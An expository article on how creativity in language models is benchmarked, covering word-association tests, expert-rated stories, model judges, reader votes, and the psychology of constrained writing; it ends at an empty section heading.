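# Creativity benchmarks for language models and the use of constrained writing as a test

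## What creativity means in a test, and what constrained writing is

A creativity benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to estimate how well a language model can produce work that is both new and good. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one piece at a time; assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Depending on the task, the model may list unrelated words or unusual uses for a household object, solve practical puzzles, or write poems and stories. One family of story benchmarks uses constrained writing, in which the text must meet stated requirements of form or content, such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet or including ten given elements.

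Studies disagree about how creative language models are. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 papers and found that the choice of task and metric can change the conclusion. Studies that measured distances between word meanings reported strong creative performance, while studies that used expert rubrics found substantial weaknesses. Some of this disagreement probably comes from different uses of the word "creativity".

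### Novelty and quality

Most psychologists who define creativity use what they call the standard definition: a creative product is new and has some value for its purpose. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out this definition in 2012, using the terms "originality" and "effectiveness". *Creativity in AI*, a 2024 survey of the field by Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, also credits it to Morris Stein in 1953 and Frank Barron in 1955. Other writers prefer "usefulness", "appropriateness" or "fit" to "effectiveness". The plainest names for the two criteria are novelty and quality.

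To be creative, something must be both new and valuable. The string "qvxu blorn teff" may never have appeared in print before, but nobody would call it creative. Kant wrote in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) treats as an early form of this definition. A well-paced, faithful retelling of Cinderella is a good story but not a new one. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Heinen and Johnson that showed the same pattern with single words. Participants saw a noun and replied with a verb. Random replies scored highest on novelty and lowest on appropriateness, common replies did the reverse, and creative replies fell in between.

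Wang and colleagues turn the definition into arithmetic, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1:

creativity = novelty × quality

A text that scores zero for either novelty or quality scores zero overall, as it should in the two examples. The formula also implies that texts with the same score are equally creative, which the definition does not. A wild text with novelty 0.9 and quality 0.4 scores 0.36, as does a moderate one with 0.6 on both, but whether they are equally creative is a matter of judgement.

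Novelty is also always relative to some population of products, as MacKinnon, Edwards and Faris point out in *Creativity*, an older encyclopedia article. Much of what a young child thinks, for example, is new to the child but commonplace to everyone else. Wang and colleagues compare stories with the Pile, a large public collection of text, and measure the share of four-word sequences in a story that never occur there. They acknowledge that this captures only surface rarity. A familiar plot in unusual phrasing would count as new.

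Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first, because it was new to Newton. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner explains this by saying that Newton did not copy. "New to its creator" is hard to apply to a program trained on a large part of the internet, but "not copied" still has a clear meaning.

### Person, process and product

The word "creative" can describe a person, a process or a product. The Center for Assessment's *Measuring Student Success Skills* (2022), a literature review for schools, follows a 1961 scheme by Rhodes that adds a fourth category, the surrounding environment, called "press". Most definitions start from the product and call a person or process creative to the extent that it yields creative products.

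Scorers in a creativity benchmark see only finished products, such as stories, and learn little about how they were made. Many philosophers think this leaves out something essential. Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over pots of paint in a studio and accidentally produces a beautiful, original picture; we would not call that person creative. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call the missing ingredient intentional agency, meaning action guided by consciously held goals. Runco, who helped formulate the standard definition of creativity, has since argued that AI systems lack intentional agency and so show only "pseudo-creativity".

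Pearson and colleagues want to drop the requirement. They treat creativity as an ability, so calling something creative means inferring that its internal organisation equips it to produce novel, valuable and surprising things. In people, visible intentions are good evidence of such an organisation, but on their account other evidence can count too. Story scores can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept that a machine's output can look creative. A benchmark can at most support a claim about ability, and one good story is weak evidence for that claim because a single good result can be an accident, like the picture made by the spilled paint.

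Some philosophers hold that a creative person must both have creative ability and be disposed to use it. A test whose requirements force a model to be inventive gives little evidence about what the model writes without them.

### Divergent and convergent thinking

Much of creativity testing goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who made creativity the subject of his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association. He distinguished divergent thinking from convergent thinking. *Divergent Versus Convergent Thinking* (Razumnikova, 2017) defines divergent thinking as producing a varied set of appropriate responses to an open question. A typical test item is "How many uses can you think of for a brick?" Convergent thinking finds the one answer that fits the given conditions. In an example from the online textbook Noba, the task is to find a word that goes with "widow",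 "bite" and "monkey". The answer is "spider".

Early enthusiasts equated creativity with divergent thinking. MacKinnon and colleagues report that researchers soon gave this up and came to think that all creative work needs both divergent and convergent thinking, in proportions that depend on the task. Constrained writing is a clear example. A writer who must fit a lighthouse, a forged letter and a left-handed violinist into one story needs convergent thinking to find a plot that accommodates all three. But no single plot is correct, and better writers will presumably use divergent thinking to consider several before choosing one.

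### How a language model produces a story

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, called a training corpus. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the basic task is to predict the next word in a sequence. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions or more in the largest models, so that the word that actually follows receives a higher probability. In a second stage, post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions with good answers and on human judgements about which of two answers is better.

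To write a story, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the story ends. This process, called sampling, can yield a different story each time for the same request. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then at T = 2 these become about 0.67 and 0.33, so the unlikely token turns up more often. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06.

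Raising the temperature is an easy way to get unusual text from a model without changing its knowledge or skill. In tests on small open models, Wang and colleagues found that doubling the temperature raised novelty by 36.5 per cent on average and cut quality by 56.1 per cent.

The same mechanism explains how a model "may be recalling a known story". If a passage occurs many times in the training corpus, training can make each of its words very probable after the words before it, and sampling will then reproduce the passage. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite studies in which models copied large amounts of their training text. A model can also copy a plot while changing the names and sentences. In either case, the story's merit comes from a text in the corpus, and a judge who has never read that text will credit the model.

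Kearns describes a related problem in other benchmarks, contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data and the model can then score well from memory. An examiner can keep the answer to a mathematics question secret, but a request for "a short story about loss" has no answer key, and the training corpus already contains a great many stories about loss, some of them very good, that a model could borrow from. A search for matching phrases would catch verbatim copying but miss a borrowed plot. It would also require access to the corpus, which the developers of commercial models generally keep private.

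### Three kinds of constraint

One response is to add constraints that make the request harder to satisfy with an existing text. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from telling the model to be creative, which leaves the task unchanged and relies on the model to depart from its usual answers. A constraint rules out some of those answers. It raises what one may call prompt specificity, which is how much a request narrows the range of texts that would answer it. A story that meets many odd requirements at once is less likely to exist already.

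Formal constraints govern the letters, sounds or layout of a text. One such constraint is a ban on the letter e, which "A fox ran across our lawn at dawn" obeys. The ban rules out "the", "he", "she" and every past tense in -ed, so writers have to rebuild ordinary sentences. A fixed metre is another formal constraint. A line of iambic pentameter, for example, has ten syllables, with the stress normally on every second one. A short program can check for a forbidden letter with certainty, but metre is harder to check because stress depends on pronunciation and context.

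Content constraints specify what the text must contain or be about. One request in CS4, a benchmark of constrained story writing, is for a story set in a coastal town, with flashbacks to the protagonists' youth. A human or machine reader has to judge whether a text meets such a constraint, for example whether one sentence of reminiscence counts as a flashback.

As used here, a prohibition bars a technique the writer has already used. If a model's first story ended with the narrator waking from a dream, the next may not. Some programming tests similarly forbid a particular algorithm. The checker must identify the technique in the earlier answer, then judge whether the new answer repeats it in a different guise. The ban on the letter e is also worded as a prohibition, but it is a constraint on form because it concerns spelling and stays the same from one answer to the next.

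Constraint satisfaction is the share of the stated requirements that a text meets, so a story with eight of ten required elements scores 0.8. It overlaps with quality. MacKinnon and colleagues say that part of a product's creativity is that it should "fit the requirements of a given situation", and a constrained prompt states some of those requirements. They add that solutions can be equally correct without being equally good. A story that lists all ten elements in its first paragraph and then ignores them scores 1.0 but has little other merit.

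Using constraints also limits the kind of creativity that a test can reveal. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes exploratory creativity, which finds new possibilities within a set of rules, from transformational creativity, which changes the rules, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key. A constrained-writing test penalizes transformational creativity, because a model loses marks if it changes the rules.

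### From a score to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. The score is a proxy for the phenomenon, which can't be measured directly. Construct validity is how well the score supports claims about the phenomenon.

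The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where it applies to tests of personality and intelligence, and it has several parts. A test has content validity if its tasks cover the important aspects of the phenomenon. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less well with tests of other things. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Long before language models, MacKinnon and colleagues complained that nobody had clearly shown that scores on creativity tests predict performance in actual creative work.

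Bean and colleagues also warn that instruction following can distort a score when the test is meant to measure something else. They recommend testing that skill separately. This advice is hard to apply to constrained writing, where following instructions is a large part of the task.

Suppose, then, that a model receives ten required elements and writes a story that contains all ten, and that a judge rates the story 8 out of 10. To get from there to "this model is creative", one has to accept a chain of claims, of which only the first two concern the accuracy of the score itself:

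1. The story really meets the constraints, and does more than name the elements in passing.
2. The rating reflects the quality of the story, and not the judge's taste for a certain style or length.
3. The story is novel relative to a stated reference, and neither its wording nor its plot comes from the training corpus.
4. The novelty is the model's own. An odd list of elements will make almost any story that includes them look odd, and the credit for that belongs to whoever wrote the list.
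5. The model can do it again, with other constraints and on repeated draws, without producing much the same story each time.
6. The ability behind these results is creativity, and not instruction following or a general competence that would raise the model's score on almost any benchmark.

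## Tests built on word association, expert ratings and reader votes

Psychologists had tested creativity in people for decades before anyone tested it in language models, and researchers began by giving models the same tasks. Each answer is only a list of uses, a single word or ten nouns. Other benchmarks have experts, language models or ordinary readers judge whole stories. Most of these tests place few restrictions on the answer.

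### Unusual uses and missing links

Questions about uses for a brick come from Guilford's Alternative Uses Task (AUT), the classic test of divergent thinking. According to *What Enables Novel Thoughts?*, a study of word associations, a typical scoring scheme combines the number of ideas with ratings of how creative, novel and useful they are. The details vary. In *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, participants had six minutes to think of unusual uses for a pen. Three raters scored each use for originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these scores across each participant's answers. They also measured fluency (the number of answers), flexibility (the number of categories they covered) and elaboration, which usually means the amount of detail.

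The AUT roughly covers both novelty and quality, because raters can mark down useless ideas. But it suits people better than language models. Six minutes limits a person, whereas a model can list hundreds of uses in that time, so its fluency score means little. The brick has also been a stock example for half a century, so the good answers may be in a model's training data. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, note that earlier researchers had observed AUT material leaking into training data.

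The Remote Associates Test (RAT) measures convergent thinking by giving people three words and asking for another word that goes with all of them. It grew out of the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's 1962 theory that creative people connect distant ideas more easily than others do. In *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*, participants had 15 seconds to find the word that goes with "cream", "skate" and "water" (ice). The score is the number of correct answers, so the test needs no raters.

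A person has to search memory for the missing word, but a language model may need much less of a search because it has learned from text in which "ice" often appears next to each of the three clues. Strong models now solve nearly all of these items. Schapiro and colleagues gave models 30 of them, and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each solved 28, although about two years of development separate GPT-4 Turbo from GPT-5.4. A correct answer also contains nothing new, since the test's designer thought of it first.

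### The Divergent Association Task

Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, proposed the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a test of divergent thinking that a computer can score. They asked 8,914 people to name ten words that were as different from each other as possible, and a program estimated how far apart the words were in meaning. The rules allow only single-word nouns and exclude proper names and specialised vocabulary.

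The program represents each word by a vector, a list of several hundred numbers computed from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so one minus the cosine can serve as a distance. The score is the average distance over all pairs of words, multiplied by 100:

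DAT score = 100 × (sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

The program uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. Four words, which make six pairs, are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone answers "cat", "dog", "thimble" and "justice", with these invented distances:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.25 |
| cat, thimble | 0.85 |
| dog, thimble | 0.85 |
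| cat, justice | 0.90 |
| dog, justice | 0.90 |
| thimble, justice | 0.95 |

The distances add up to 4.70, so the score is 100 × 4.70 ÷ 6, or 78.3. If the person replaces "dog" with "volcano", which is 0.85 from "cat" and 0.90 from each of the other two words, the sum rises to 5.35 and the score to 89.2. The closely related pair "cat" and "dog" had lowered the score by about eleven points.

The formula does not take into account whether the words are useful. In Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), Olson warned that the task "measures only a sliver of one type of creativity". But it is quick and cheap, and researchers soon gave it to language models. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) reported that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people when the software always chose the most likely next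 token. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above the human average.

Models still do well on the DAT. Schapiro and colleagues found that 55 models averaged 81.1 and people averaged 78.4, although the two figures were calculated with slightly different sets of word vectors. They also wrote a simple program that averaged 94.1 by starting from a random noun and repeatedly adding the noun least similar, on average, to those already on its list. A high DAT score therefore requires no creativity, or at least no more than a simple program can have.

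The test also scores each list separately, so a model can score well while repeating the same words across lists, which few people would consider inventive. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the 55 models, but at the lowest of three temperature settings it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

### Random nouns outscore the models

Nakajima and colleagues tested the DAT more directly in January 2026. They collected 500 answers at each temperature from each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and compared them with two baselines they considered to have no creative ability. For the first, a program drew ten nouns at random from WordNet, a lexical database of English. For the second, they told the same models to name ten words that would maximise the DAT score.

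No model scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature. Most models also scored higher with the prompt about maximising the score than with the ordinary DAT prompt. Nakajima and colleagues conclude that the DAT is not a valid measure of creativity in language models.

The random baseline had an advantage because the DAT prompt told the models to avoid specialised vocabulary, while the random draw excluded only phrases, proper nouns and numerals. Rare words tend to get inflated distances. The researchers switched to a different kind of word vector to reduce this effect, but it did not disappear. Some of the gap may therefore come from obscure nouns that a model following the prompt would have avoided.

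Even so, random nouns should do well on this test, because two words picked at random from a dictionary are seldom closely related. People cannot easily pick words that way. They have to think of a word, notice that it is related to their last answer, and look for a less related one, so a high score from a person is some evidence that they can reach distant ideas. A program can get the same score without doing any of this. The result for the second baseline is harder to interpret, because a model that chooses better words after being told the name of the test is still choosing them rather than picking them at random. The result does show that a model's score depends on how familiar the model is with the test and on how the researcher words the request.

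Schapiro and colleagues did find that models with higher DAT scores tend to write better, but something other than the content of the test must explain the correlation.

### A cue word and a chain of associations

Nakajima and colleagues designed the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT) to account for quality as well. The model again names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, but each must have some association with a cue word. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a list that included "fragmentation", "harmony", "aggregate" and "coalition". An opposite such as "fragmentation" can count as associated with the cue, which seems right.

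The CDAT has two scores. Novelty is the DAT score of the list. Appropriateness measures how close the words are to the cue:

appropriateness = 100 × (1 + average cosine between each word and the cue)

The result is 100 if the words are on average at right angles to the cue, and higher if they are closer. A model qualifies for ranking only if its words, across all the cues, are significantly closer to the cue than random nouns are. The researchers then rank the qualifying models by novelty alone.

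All 15 models passed the test, which used 539 cues. Smaller, faster models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku generally scored higher for novelty than larger models such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to stay closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models more conservative, but they call this a hypothesis because the models also differ in size, design and training data.

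Whether the smaller models are more creative depends on how one weighs novelty against appropriateness. Random nouns set a low threshold for the appropriateness gate, and a model that passes gets no further credit for closeness to the cue. The models that no other model beats on both scores together include small and large ones. The gate can still matter for weaker models. When Schapiro and colleagues ran the CDAT on their larger set, Qwen3-14B had one of the highest novelty scores, which would have placed it near the top under the plain DAT formula, but it failed the gate at every temperature.

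The cue word makes the prompt a little more specific and constrains the content enough to disqualify a random list. But each word has to fit only the cue, not the other words. "Guitar", "cliff" and "cradle" all go with "rock", and the list doesn't have to connect them to each other, whereas a story containing all three would need a reason for them to appear together.

Ziliang Qiu and Renfen Hu introduced Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE) in 2025. The model gets a seed word, produces three associations with it, and continues each one into a chain of 20 words. Every word should relate only to the word just before it. In one chain from Schapiro and colleagues, small steps lead from "rock" through "beach", "hourglass" and "clock" to "smoke", "dog" and "shirt", a long way from the starting word.

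To score a chain, the program finds the average distance of each word after the first from all the earlier words, and averages the results. For example, in the chain "rock", "stone", "pebble", again with invented distances, "stone" is 0.20 from "rock", so its value is 0.20. "Pebble" is 0.25 from "stone" and 0.35 from "rock", so its value is 0.30. The chain scores 0.25, the mean of the two values. A chain that drifts to other subjects will score higher than one that keeps returning to kinds of stone. Because PACE does not prompt the model for distant words, it may reflect the model's ordinary habits of association more closely than the DAT does. However, it does not measure quality, and a chain of associations has no purpose that it could serve well or badly.

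### Fourteen questions about a short story

Tests based on word lists leave out most of what writers do. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for finished stories, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. It is named after the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, an older psychological test that uses the same four dimensions as the pen experiment: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The new test's judging method draws on the Consensual Assessment Technique, which assumes that the most valid assessment of a creative work is the collective judgement of experts in its field.

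Eight experts, including professors of creative writing, a novelist and a screenwriter, proposed 126 ways to assess fiction along the four dimensions. The researchers merged these into 14 yes-or-no questions, and a story's score is its number of "yes" answers.

They then collected 12 short stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised each plot in one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from that sentence. This gave 12 groups of four stories, each group sharing one plot. Ten new experts, who had not helped to write the questions, read the stories without knowing who had written them. Three experts judged each group, giving 2,016 answers in total, and explained every one. The table shows the percentage of answers that were "yes".

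| Question, shortened | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluency** | | | | |
| Do the elements form a satisfying whole? | 91.7 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Is the pacing balanced? | 94.4 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| Are scene and summary in balance? | 91.7 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 88.9 | 13.9 | 36.1 | 5.6 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 |
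| **Flexibility** | | | | |
| Are inner life and outward action in balance? | 91.7 | 36.1 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| Are there diverse, convincing perspectives? | 72.2 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Are the turns both surprising and appropriate? | 88.9 | 30.6 | 19.4 | 11.1 |
| **Originality** | | | | |
| Is the form original? | 63.9 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 91.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 |
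| Will an average reader get an original idea from it? | 75.0 | 11.1 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| **Elaboration** | | | | |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| Are the characters suitably complex? | 61.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Is there a subtext? | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| **Average** | **84.7** | **30.0** | **27.9** | **8.7** |

The models came closest on pacing and the balance of scene and summary, and did worst on original form and subtext. One expert complained that characters in the machine stories explained their situation and feelings too directly, and another found the same phrases, such as "inky sky", in story after story.

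The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, with an average Fleiss kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their total scores for each story correlated at 0.69, which Chakrabarty and colleagues treat as good evidence that the 14 questions work as a set. Part of this correlation probably comes from the choice of stories. A quarter were professional fiction and the rest were much weaker, so experts who could tell the two apart would largely agree on the totals, even if they disagreed about finer differences.

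The comparison was also severe. The human stories had all been published in a leading magazine and none were by amateurs, so the results show a gap between models and some of the best published writers, but not how most people would compare. The models' stories were often too short at first, and the researchers had the models expand them, up to 20 times, until they were within 200 words of the originals. This padding might explain some of the experts' complaints, such as repetitive events and drawn-out endings. Chakrabarty and colleagues also supplied the plots, partly because earlier work had found models poor at inventing their own.

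These pass rates are out of date, since all three models are from 2022 or 2023. Surge AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, has since run a larger comparison of newer models, called Hemingway-bench. Professional writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, and models from Google and Anthropic took the top three places. The writers judged each answer's overall quality and eight aspects of it, including creativity, coherence and humour. But they compared models only with each other, so the ranking does not show how far the models still fall short of professional fiction.

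### Rankings from model judges and from readers

Expert reading is expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid about $20 for each story assessment, which took roughly half an hour. A cheaper option is a model judge, a language model that grades or compares texts in place of a human reader.

EQ-Bench Creative Writing is part of EQ-Bench, a family of benchmarks that also covers emotional intelligence and longer fiction. In the procedure Schapiro and colleagues describe, each model answers the same 32 prompts, which the designers chose to be difficult in areas such as humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual points of view. A Claude Sonnet model compares the answers of two models at a time, using nine criteria. The software turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains points by winning, and gains more by beating a stronger opponent. The designers also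 try to correct for known weaknesses of model judges, such as a bias towards long answers or poetic language that makes little sense.

Models have improved greatly on this measure. In the ratings that Schapiro and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 Turbo has 519 points and GPT-5.4 has 2,019. How reliable such numbers are depends on the judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues also put their 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, and the models' answers showed almost no correlation with the experts', but both those models and the stories they judged are now outdated.

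LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by user votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, explains that a visitor submits a prompt to two randomly selected anonymous models, then picks the better response, declares a tie or rejects both. The creative-writing ranking uses the votes on creative-writing prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* contains 128,287 Arena comparisons among 53 models, on all subjects.

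The difference between two Elo ratings corresponds to an expected share of wins. On the usual scale, model A should win against model B with this frequency:

A's expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

In the creative-writing ratings that Schapiro and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,467 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo has 1,187. Under the formula, Opus 4.6 should win about 83 per cent of the votes between them. It should win only about 50.7 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5, which has 1,462 points.

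The Arena's advantages are that people write their own prompts, so developers cannot prepare answers to a fixed list, and that voters have a use for what they request. But voters don't give reasons. One may prefer a story for its originality and another for its length or happy ending, and both votes count the same. Willison adds that the Arena's scores influence billions of dollars of investment, which gives developers a strong incentive to produce whatever voters prefer.

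### What an open request leaves unmeasured

A judge can recognize a borrowed story only if they know the original. Chakrabarty and colleagues made sure that their experts had not read the *New Yorker* stories and told them not to use search engines. This was necessary to keep the test blind, but it also meant that an expert could not look up a suspiciously good passage. The stories were published between August 2020 and May 2023, so some may have been in the models' training data, and a one-sentence plot summary might have been enough for a model to reproduce parts of them. There is no sign that this happened, and the models' low scores make it unlikely to have mattered much, but copying would be harder to rule out for a stronger model that had memorized more of its training data.

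Open requests also do little to separate strong models. Surge AI's prompts include parents asking for bedtime stories, and most current models can write a decent one. When both answers are competent, readers' choices depend more on taste, and it takes many votes to detect a small difference in skill. EQ-Bench's designers looked for harder subjects. Surge AI also added demanding prompts, some with specific creative constraints, such as writing in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. More requirements should make a task harder still if they interfere with one another, but ten requirements that all suit the same familiar plot would add little difficulty.

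According to Stanford AIMS Lab, different pairs of models in the Arena almost never receive the same prompt. A model's rating therefore averages over many unlike tasks. Giving every model the same prompt helps, but the answers can still be hard to compare. Asked for "a short story about loss", one model can write a quiet scene in a hospice and another a farce about missing luggage. A reader can prefer one without being able to say which better answers the request.

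Chakrabarty and colleagues dealt with this by giving every model the same one-sentence plot and a target length. The plot was in effect a content constraint, and it let the experts compare how four writers handled the same material. With a longer list of requirements, judges can compare how each story used every item. But a rubric designed for free composition may not suit stories written to such a list. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their question about original form could undervalue a story that is inventive within strict formal limits.

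## Why constraints are thought to draw out creativity in people

The best-known group of writers to use constraints is the Oulipo, short for *Ouvroir de littérature potentielle* ("workshop of potential literature"), which Raymond Queneau and François Le Lionnais founded in Paris in 1960. Its members write under formal rules that they invent or revive. Georges Perec's *La Disparition* (1969), a 300-page novel about a man who has disappeared, never uses the letter e, the most common letter in French.

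Perec's novel shows that good writing is possible under a severe constraint. It doesn't show that the constraint made the writing good, because there is no version with e's to compare it with. It also doesn't show that avoiding the letter is a good test of a writer, since a patient person with a good dictionary and no ideas could probably do it for 300 pages too. Perec chose the rule himself and published a success, while people who tried something similar and gave up left no books to compare with his.

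Other artists have praised constraints in general terms. Stravinsky said that unrestricted freedom caused him anguish, and Dr. Seuss wrote *Green Eggs and Ham* with only 50 different words because his publisher challenged him to. *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (Haught-Tromp, 2016) collects such cases and then tests on students whether constraints can draw out creativity.

### Ruling out the first answer

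People asked for ideas usually start with conventional ones and become more original as they go on. Psychologists call this the serial order effect. *Does Thinking in Opposites in Order to Think Differently Improve Creativity?* (Bianchi and Branchini, 2023) describes two explanations. The first is that a person's initial understanding of the problem activates closely related concepts, which are easy to follow and hard to move away from. The second is that people begin by retrieving answers from memory and later switch to better strategies. The effect is weaker or absent in people with high fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), who have original ideas sooner.

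An old experiment by Karl Duncker shows how strongly a first interpretation can hold people back. Preis (2020) describes it in *Does Labelling Preinventive Forms Cause Functional Fixedness?* Duncker asked people to fix candles to a door using tacks, matches and some small boxes. The solution was to use the boxes as platforms. People found it more often when the boxes lay empty beside the tacks than when the boxes held the tacks and so already had a use.

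A constraint might help by ruling out the usual answer. Someone writing a birthday greeting thinks first of cake, candles and gifts. If the greeting has to mention a frog, the writer must change those ideas or find others. Haught-Tromp compares the unconstrained writer to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there.

Requiring a birthday message to mention a frog leaves a writer with far fewer options, so they can explore each one in more depth. Haught-Tromp thinks writer's block comes partly from having too many options, and links it to research on shopping and other decisions in which people with too many options made worse choices.

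A constraint can block a habit or narrow the search without doing both. Banning the word "cake" blocks one habit but leaves nearly everything else open. Requiring a frog narrows the search a great deal, but a lazy writer can still include a cake. In *Crossing Disciplines*, the psychologist Patricia Stokes argues that creative work needs paired constraints, where one precludes something familiar and the other promotes a substitute. Painting by numbers involves neither, because the kit supplies the whole solution.

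Stokes's main example is Matisse. Around 1905 he ruled out the coloured shapes of his academic training in favour of separate lines of bright colour. A few years later he replaced those lines with flat, outlined shapes. When illness confined him to bed and he could no longer paint at an easel, he cut shapes out of coloured paper and had assistants paste them. Matisse chose some of these constraints but not others, and Stokes allows that the work might have ended differently without the illness.

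Stokes's account explains why a lipogram, a text that avoids a given letter, is hard to write. The ban on e rules out words without supplying substitutes, so the writer has to find them in every sentence. But as evidence, the Matisse case has the same weakness as Perec's novel. Stokes works backwards from a famous success, and almost any change of style can be described as giving up one thing for another.

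### Greeting cards and invented objects

In Haught-Tromp's first experiment, 64 undergraduates each wrote eight two-line rhymes for greeting cards, with messages such as "Happy birthday" and "I am sorry". They had no time limit and were asked to make the rhymes unusual and striking as well as appropriate. In one block, each rhyme had to include a given noun, such as "vest", "frog", "kite" or "harp", while the other block had no required nouns. Half of the students did the constrained block first. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis then rated every rhyme for creativity from 1 to 10.

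After Haught-Tromp excluded five participants, the constrained rhymes averaged 5.18 and the unconstrained ones 4.29. The standard deviations were close to 1, so the gap is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Partial eta squared was 0.53, meaning that the constraint accounted for about half of the variation that remained after the analysis removed the effects of order and stable differences between participants.

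The order of the blocks mattered too:

| Order | Constrained rhymes | Unconstrained rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained block first | 5.23 | 4.80 |
| Unconstrained block first | 5.14 | 3.83 |

Students who had already written rhymes with required nouns wrote better rhymes without them than students who had not yet faced the requirement. One student from the first group hoped that the reader would soon feel better than a mouse with a thousand pounds of cheddar. A typical rhyme from the second group was "I will write you a letter / To help you feel better." General practice at rhyming can't be the whole explanation, because the constrained rhymes were no better when they came second. In the first blocks, where nothing could have carried over, constrained rhymes scored 1.4 points higher than unconstrained ones.

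In a second experiment, 48 other students had to use the first four concrete nouns they thought of. Their constrained rhymes averaged 5.13 and their unconstrained ones 4.36 (partial eta squared = 0.46). The carry-over appeared again but was smaller.

As with any odd requirement, the person who picked the noun may deserve some of the credit for the constrained rhymes. Letting students pick their own nouns only partly solves this problem, because they wrote the nouns down before fitting them to the messages. The carry-over is better evidence because those rhymes contained no required word, but the students may have learned from the first block that the experimenter liked odd, concrete images. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other (the intraclass correlations were 0.62 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a two-line rhyme with one required noun is very different from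 a story with ten required elements. Haught-Tromp leaves open how many constraints would be best and whether formal ones, such as a required first letter, would work as well.

The psychologist Ronald Finke had found something similar with objects. In the experiments he reported in *Creative Imagery* (1990), people mentally combined three parts, such as cylinders and hooks, into one object and worked out a use for it. The parts came from a set of 15, and the use had to belong to one of eight categories, such as furniture or weapons. Finke varied whether the participant or the experimenter chose the parts and the category. According to Preis, highly creative inventions were most common when the experimenter chose the category. People who choose their own category can pick one that the object already resembles, but people who are assigned furniture may have to find a chair in something that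 looks like a weapon.

Some restrictions reduce creativity. Haught-Tromp cites experiments by Teresa Amabile and co-workers in which people were less creative when they were watched, expected to be evaluated or were promised a reward. Haught-Tromp proposes that limits on the task help creativity, while social control harms it. A constrained-writing test for people would involve both, since anyone taking a test expects to be evaluated.

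### Too few constraints and too many

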